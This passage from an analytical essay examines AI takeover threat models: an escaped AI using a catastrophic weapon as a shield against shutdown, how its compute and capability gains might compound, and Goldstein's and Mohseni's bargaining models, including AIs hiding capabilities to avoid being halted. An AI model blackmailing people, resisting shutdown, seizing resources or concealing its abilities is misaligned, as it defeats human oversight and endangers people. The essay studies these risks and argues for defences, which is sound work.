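He doesn't dwell on the problem of an AI that wants to be off but can't switch itself off. It might threaten people to make them do it. They could end the blackmail by agreeing, but this would be safe only if switching the AI off also made its weapon harmless.

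A milder approach is to train AIs not to care how long they run. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes experiments in a simple computer game where an AI collects coins and can press a button to make the game last five moves instead of two. An ordinary AI usually learns to extend the game and collect more coins. One trained to be neutral extends it only about half the time. The neutral AI has less reason to resist shutdown, but it gives up coins, and the game's designer can make that loss as large as they like. An AI company would have to accept a similar loss of performance before it knew whether its model was dangerous.

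### What it costs to use the switch

Conitzer also warns that people could come to depend on a very capable AI, perhaps for their survival, because it helps them with almost everything and has never managed to switch itself off. It could then find the button and shut itself down.

The same dependence would make people reluctant to shut the AI down themselves. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June 2026, cyber-defenders lost access to Mythos 5, which they were using to protect other people's systems. They had other tools, and the loss lasted less than three weeks. A country that had handed its hospitals, power grid and air defences to one AI would risk losing far more by shutting it down.

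The tolerance rule can include this cost. Let C be the harm that the shutdown itself does to the people who order it. The defender then tolerates the AI's gain when

L < C + (1 − s) × p × D

With s at 0.6, the last part is 8, and the defender resists to avoid losing 10. If C is 3, the total loss from resisting rises to 11, and the defender gives in. If C is more than 10, the defender gives in even when s is 1 and an attempt to disarm the AI is certain to work, so the AI would need no weapon.

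C is easier to change than most of the other terms, because people can work on it before a crisis and without knowing anything about the AI's goals. Perez recommends backup systems that don't depend on AI. A power company that keeps enough trained staff to run the grid by hand could turn its AI off and still supply power, though it will pay for those staff every year and may never need them.

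## How fast gains grow behind the shield

A gain compounds when it makes the next gain easier. Seized land rarely compounds much, but an AI might turn a few stolen chips into many more. Governments that expect this have reason to fight over a gain they would otherwise tolerate.

### Whether conquest pays

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, argues that conquerors who ruthlessly crush opposition can profitably force an industrial society to work for them. His cases include Germany's occupations in both world wars, Japan's empire, the Allied occupation of Germany's Ruhr district in the 1920s, and the Soviet Union's dealings with Eastern Europe.

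Holding conquered territory is still expensive. The conqueror has to pay for a garrison whose soldiers can't fight elsewhere. People who hate the occupier work slowly, go on strike or blow up railways. When French and Belgian troops entered the Ruhr in January 1923 to collect coal that Germany owed as reparations, German workers, backed by their government, refused to cooperate until September. Other countries can add sanctions, as Western governments did in 2022 when they froze about 300 billion dollars of the Russian central bank's reserves. As a hypothetical example, if a province yields 10 a year, the garrison costs 5, and resistance and sanctions cost 2 each, the conqueror has 1 left to spend on the next province.

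Brooks (1999) argues in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* that the benefits of conquest have fallen significantly in the most advanced economies because companies now spread production across borders. A conqueror may capture a modern factory whose parts, designs and customers are all abroad. Liberman and Brooks could both be right, since most of Liberman's cases come from an age of coal and steel.

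States mostly take land in small pieces and by surprise. *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (Altman 2017) counts 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016. States gained land by threats far less often, which fits the poor record of compellence. Altman's newer book covers 175 attempts at conquest up to 2024. According to Dartmouth's Dickey Center, it finds that large conquests have become rarer since 1945 while small seizures have continued, and that many have more to do with image or domestic politics than with profit.

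Seized land can still help a state take more. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and in February 2022 its troops advanced from there into southern Ukraine. But the eight years in between gave Ukraine time to build a much better army. Slides by the research firm NSI (2018) describe the fait accompli as viable only when aims are limited. Because land leads to further gains slowly, it is easier to believe that a state seizing it has limited aims.

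### How an AI's gains could compound

An AI could increase its holdings in three ways: by running more copies of itself, by getting money, and by making itself better.

Copying itself is the simplest way for an AI to add to its gains. An AI that controls spare chips can start another copy, which can look for more chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI systems are as good as experts and cost no more to run than today's. Leading developers now employ thousands. An AI that held a developer's data centres would have plenty of workers, but the copies would have to share the chips with any experiments they ran.

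Money can buy more chips, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI companies already grow this way. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which helps to make better models. But outside investors still provide most of the money these companies spend. An AI in hiding would find it hard to raise billions from investors. Theft is a poor substitute, since the combined takings of all ransomware gangs in 2025 would pay for only a small part of one very large data centre. The AI would also need people to sell it the chips, install them and keep quiet.

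An AI that improves its own software could get more out of the chips it already has, with no deliveries and no new activity visible by satellite. If the improved AI were also better at AI research, it could find the next improvement sooner. This feedback is what could make an AI's gains grow far faster than any conquest, so how fast they grow depends heavily on whether AI research has begun to speed itself up.

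### Whether AI research speeds itself up

Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI systems wrote over 80 percent of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. These figures are all self-reported, and they measure how much the companies use AI rather than how much faster their research goes.

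Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how strong the feedback would have to be. They ask when progress would keep accelerating with no more human researchers and no more training compute. The answer depends on three quantities, which have to multiply to more than 1:

return to research × extra research effort from better AI × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to train a model of a given ability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to that score.

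That leaves the middle quantity, and they find that each extra point has to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. At that rate, 7 points nearly triple the research effort, which is about what it takes to triple efficiency again. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive.

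Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. This puts the estimated actual gain at about 9 percent per point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the gain, and they conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

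That conclusion could easily change. The 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and according to the paper, the true figure has probably been rising. The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, but one estimate cited in the paper is tenfold. Using that estimate in the formula and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which 9 percent would exceed. But if research effort has lately grown much faster than threefold, as OpenAI's hundredfold figure suggests, the threshold is higher than 15 percent.

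*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reaches a similarly undecided answer with a different model. The model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research each chip produces on those tasks. If only the share grows, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks. If only the output per chip grows, the tasks that still need people limit progress. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve fast enough. It happened in 49 percent of the simulations, and output per chip was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of them. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, which would make an acceleration harder.

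AI systems may also be getting better at choosing which experiments to run, an ability researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how much compute good taste is worth. This measure used to double with every 15.7 points on the same index, and more recently has doubled with every 4.6. But the test's tasks ran on a single chip, and frontier research is much larger and messier.

Chan and colleagues agree that the gains haven't reached the threshold yet, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. They are more worried about what would happen after AI took over all the research. If the return to research matched historical estimates and nothing else slowed progress, it could then become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

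All of this evidence is about companies that have thousands of staff and enormous data centres and can read each other's published work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that shared improvements can make research as a whole self-amplifying even when no single organisation's research is. An AI cut off behind its shield might therefore improve itself more slowly than outside companies improve their AIs. An AI that nobody suspects would not have this disadvantage, because its developers would improve it.

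### What slows the growth

Chips are the most obvious limit. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. Making more takes years of building and manufacturing. The most advanced chips also depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Like Brooks's conqueror, an AI that captured a chip factory would hold only one stage of a process that people elsewhere have to keep running.

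Data centres need electricity and local acceptance. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. An AI that had just threatened mass murder would probably face stronger opposition.

Better software gets around some of this, though perhaps not for long. Some improvements in algorithms only help when there is enough compute to use them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

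C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 10, C is 100. If A rises to 1,000 while T stays at 10, C is still 100. Real progress probably isn't this restricted, but it would mean that an AI with a fixed number of chips eventually got nothing from further research.

AI may also be good at improving only part of the process. If two steps each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by about half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts of growth for this reason. Time also limits growth, since a large training run can take three months or more, although developers can keep improving a model after its main training. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that the presence of a feedback loop isn't enough to predict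 how fast something will grow, or whether its growth will run away at all.

Growth in hardware also attracts attention, because somebody has to supply the power and construct the buildings, but growth in software might go unnoticed. The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* allows research to become self-amplifying before anyone can see it accelerate. An AI's promise to keep its power use below a fixed number of megawatts would therefore be a weak reassurance to governments. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the same chips could do the work of nine times as many after two years without using more electricity.

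### A worked example

Suppose an AI holds 0.1 percent of some resource, such as the world's AI compute, and its share doubles every four months. This rate is only illustrative, since nobody has measured how fast an escaped AI would grow. Six doublings in two years would raise its share 64-fold, to 6.4 percent. Over the same two years, a state that began with a 0.1 percent share of something and increased that share by 3 percent a year would reach about 0.106 percent.

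Suppose supply is also limited. In any four months, the AI can get at most an extra 0.1 percent of the total, because the rest is well guarded or not for sale.

| Months | Doubling every four months | Doubling with limited supply | Growing 3 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.102% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.104% |
| 24 | 6.4% | 0.7% | 0.106% |

The limit makes little difference for the first eight months, but after two years the AI has about a ninth of the 6.4 percent it would have had without the limit. It would need 21 years to reach 6.4 percent. Some limit must eventually apply, because a share that kept doubling would pass 100 percent after 40 months.

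What is doubling also matters. If the AI's own stock of chips doubled every four months while the world's stock grew 3.3-fold a year, the AI's share would be only about 0.6 percent after two years. An AI's stock can grow very fast and still be small compared with everyone else's, because they are buying chips too.

### What growth does to the shield

The tolerance rule's base case, in which a defender accepts a loss of 10 to avoid an expected 20, assumes that the loss will stay at 10. Suppose the defender thinks the loss is equally likely to stay at 10 or grow to 50. Giving in then has an expected loss of 30, so the defender does better to resist. With these numbers, it should give in only if it thinks the chance of growth is below 25 percent. Given how little the experts agree about AI research, it is hard to see how a government could be that confident.

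Something like this happened in Europe before the Second World War. In September 1938 Britain and France let Germany take the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia, after Hitler said it was his last territorial demand. In March 1939 he took Prague, along with Czech arms factories and tanks that the German army later used against France. Later that month, Britain promised to defend Poland. Poland had not become more important to Britain in those six months, but British leaders no longer believed that Hitler would stop taking territory.

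Rapid growth therefore weakens a shield at the start, when the AI needs it most. Once the AI has its own power stations, factories and robots, it may not need a shield, because people may be unable to remove it even if they don't fear its weapon. The dangerous period for the AI is the time before that, and faster growth shortens it.

Scarce chips slow an AI's growth, which makes the AI easier to tolerate because the defender expects to lose less. An AI that could only ever grow at 3 percent a year would be much like a state that had stolen a province, and its shield might last for decades. But it would also get much less out of the shield, because in Shulman's argument the point of holding governments off is to build an economy that can do without people.

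### Goldstein on power shifts

Goldstein treats growth in AIs' power as a reason to expect war. In his version of the bargaining model, people and AIs choose between war and a deal twice. Whoever wins a war in the first round keeps the winnings in the second. If they make a deal instead, the AI may be much stronger by the second round and demand better terms. People who expect this may prefer to fight while they can still win, and an AI that expects them to fight may strike first.

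Whether people and the AI can reach a deal depends on how far the balance of power will shift. In an invented example, the prize is worth 100 in each of two rounds, a war destroys a fifth of it, and people have a 90 percent chance of winning now. War now is worth 144 to them (0.9 × 160). If their chance will fall to 10 percent by the second round, the AI could then get 72 by fighting (0.9 × 80), so people can hope for at most 28 from a deal in that round. Even if the AI gave them everything in the first round, peace would be worth only 128, less than war now. If their chance will fall only to 50 percent, peace could be worth up to 160, so a deal is possible.

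Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a large shift in power. Models improve predictably as developers use more data and compute, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may eventually improve themselves. The sudden gains worry him most, because rivals can adjust a bargain while power shifts gradually, but not when it jumps. A fast shift also leaves the weaker side less time to find allies or build its own strength.

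He thinks a bargain over self-improvement would be unstable for the same reason as one over the Golan Heights. If people allow an AI to improve itself a little, it becomes a little stronger and can ask for more. An off-switch has the same problem in reverse, since an AI that accepts one gives up power.

States sometimes fight for this reason. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting a bomb. But states often hold back, as the United States did when it considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and then let China test a bomb in 1964. A declining power has less reason to fight if its rival can't grow much further, and Goldstein cites research that supports this. The limits on chips and electricity therefore count against his conclusion, at least while they last. He also restricts his argument to AIs about as powerful as humanity, and a self-improving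 AI might not stay in that range for long.

His remedy is to cap the growth of AI capabilities and rule out self-improvement, which would deal with the cause directly. But these limits would have to be in place before any AI had a shield, because a shielded AI could refuse them like any other demand.

### Mohseni's model of leverage

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, November 2026) examines what sort of peace people could get. It models people and an AI dividing one unit of resources. It compares what people end up with to what they had before AI, since a peaceful deal that both sides accept can still leave people worse off than before. The other main variable is the AI's bargaining power.

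| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| κ | The AI's capability, or how much it produces from each unit of resources |
| θ | Its independence, or the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without people |
| γ | What people could cost it in a conflict, as a fraction of its full output |
| δ | The fraction of their earlier welfare that people would lose in a conflict |
| α | Its alignment, or how much it cares about people |

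Call the share of resources that people need to be as well off as before x. If the AI doesn't care about people at all, it will leave them better off than before only if

x < 1 − θ + γ

The right-hand side is people's leverage, which comes partly from the AI's need for them (1 − θ) and partly from the damage they can do (γ). Suppose people need 30 percent of the resources. If the AI would lose half its productivity without them, their leverage is at least 50 percent and a good deal is possible. If it would lose only 10 percent, and people could destroy another 10 percent of its output, their leverage is 20 percent, which is too little for such a deal.

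Capability doesn't appear in the condition, so a very capable AI that still needs people could leave them well off. But compounding growth affects both parts of the leverage, θ and γ. An AI that builds its own robots and power stations raises θ. If people can destroy 10 units of output, γ falls from 10 percent to 1 percent as the AI's output grows from 100 units to 1,000.

A group that supplies something an AI needs has leverage only if the AI can't get it elsewhere. If several groups can supply it, the AI can make them compete until each gets no more than it would without a deal. Governments that competed to host an AI could lose their leverage even while the AI still depended heavily on hosts.

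Catastrophic leverage enters the model through δ, which is what people would lose if talks failed. A weapon that could kill millions raises δ, and Mohseni proves that as δ rises, the share people get falls or stays the same. This can happen even if the AI never uses or mentions the weapon.

Mohseni then lets people choose, after a first agreement, whether to halt the AI or let it grow. They halt it if the next agreement would leave them with less than the first. The next agreement is worse for them if the AI is more independent, has more bargaining power or could fight a more damaging conflict, so they halt the AI when they expect it to be at its strongest later. Halting is wasteful if the AI's growth could have made both sides richer. Both would then have preferred a binding promise to share the gains, but an AI that will soon be stronger has trouble making one.

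In the model, people who halt keep everything the first agreement gave them. A shield is meant to take that option away. Suppose the first agreement is worth 60 to people and they expect the next to be worth 45. Without a shield they halt, because that saves them 15. If the AI's weapon adds an expected loss of 20 to halting, they let the AI continue. But if they expected the next agreement to be worth 30, they would still halt, because halting would save them 30. A shield therefore gives much better protection to an AI that will become somewhat stronger than to one that will become overwhelmingly stronger.

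A rule of halting any AI that becomes too capable would also give capable AIs a reason to hide their capabilities. In Mohseni's model, all of them do, even the well-meaning ones, if hiding takes little effort and tests are unlikely to catch them. People would then estimate the AI's future growth from results it had chosen to show them.

The gloomier conclusions depend on Mohseni's stated but unproven assumptions that AIs become more independent and better at bargaining as they become more capable, and that people's ability to hurt them doesn't keep pace. AIs seem likely to become independent eventually, but it could take a long time because chips are so hard to make. Economists have also suggested that new tasks for people might keep appearing. As long as θ stays low, a good peace is possible in the model even with an AI that cares nothing for anyone.

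### Whether trade could keep the peace

Some writers think trade would give both sides enough to lose from a conflict. Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose that AIs should be able to own property and make contracts. An AI with these rights could earn money from people year after year, and would lose that income if it attacked them. Goldstein connects this to research suggesting that trading partners are less likely to fight, and that a rising power with a good trading relationship has less reason to reject the existing terms. An AI that could rent a data centre legally would also have less need to seize one.

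Trade didn't stop Britain and Germany from going to war in 1914, when each was among the other's best customers. Mohseni's objection, which is more specific to AI, is that trade keeps the peace only while future trade is worth more than what an attack would bring, and people have less and less to sell as the AI learns to do without them. Even if people can always add something, it has to be worth more than the resources they use up. Tractors and motor vehicles didn't make horses useless, but the number of horses and mules in the United States still fell by more than half. Mohseni notes that Salib and Goldstein themselves set aside the most capable AIs, which may need nothing from people.

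Matthew Barnett argues, much as Shulman does, that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them, because it would give up little by sparing them. Mohseni accepts this if the AI's goals can be satisfied and people want only to live comfortably. The argument fails if the AI always has a use for more land and energy, or if people also want to be able to correct it. Nobody knows which kind of AI developers will end up with. But an AI that has already threatened a catastrophe to keep its servers has shown that it doesn't regard living alongside people as a small sacrifice.

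The case for trade is strongest for AIs that have made no threats and still need a great deal from people. But even these AIs can buy more compute if they can earn money and own property. Goldstein recommends both trade and a cap on AI growth. A government that wanted both would have to limit what AIs could buy with their earnings.

Mohseni advises binding AI systems to future terms while people can still halt them, because any later arrangement will reflect the systems' greater bargaining power. An AI with a working shield has already made halting it dangerous, so people would need to secure good terms before it had one.
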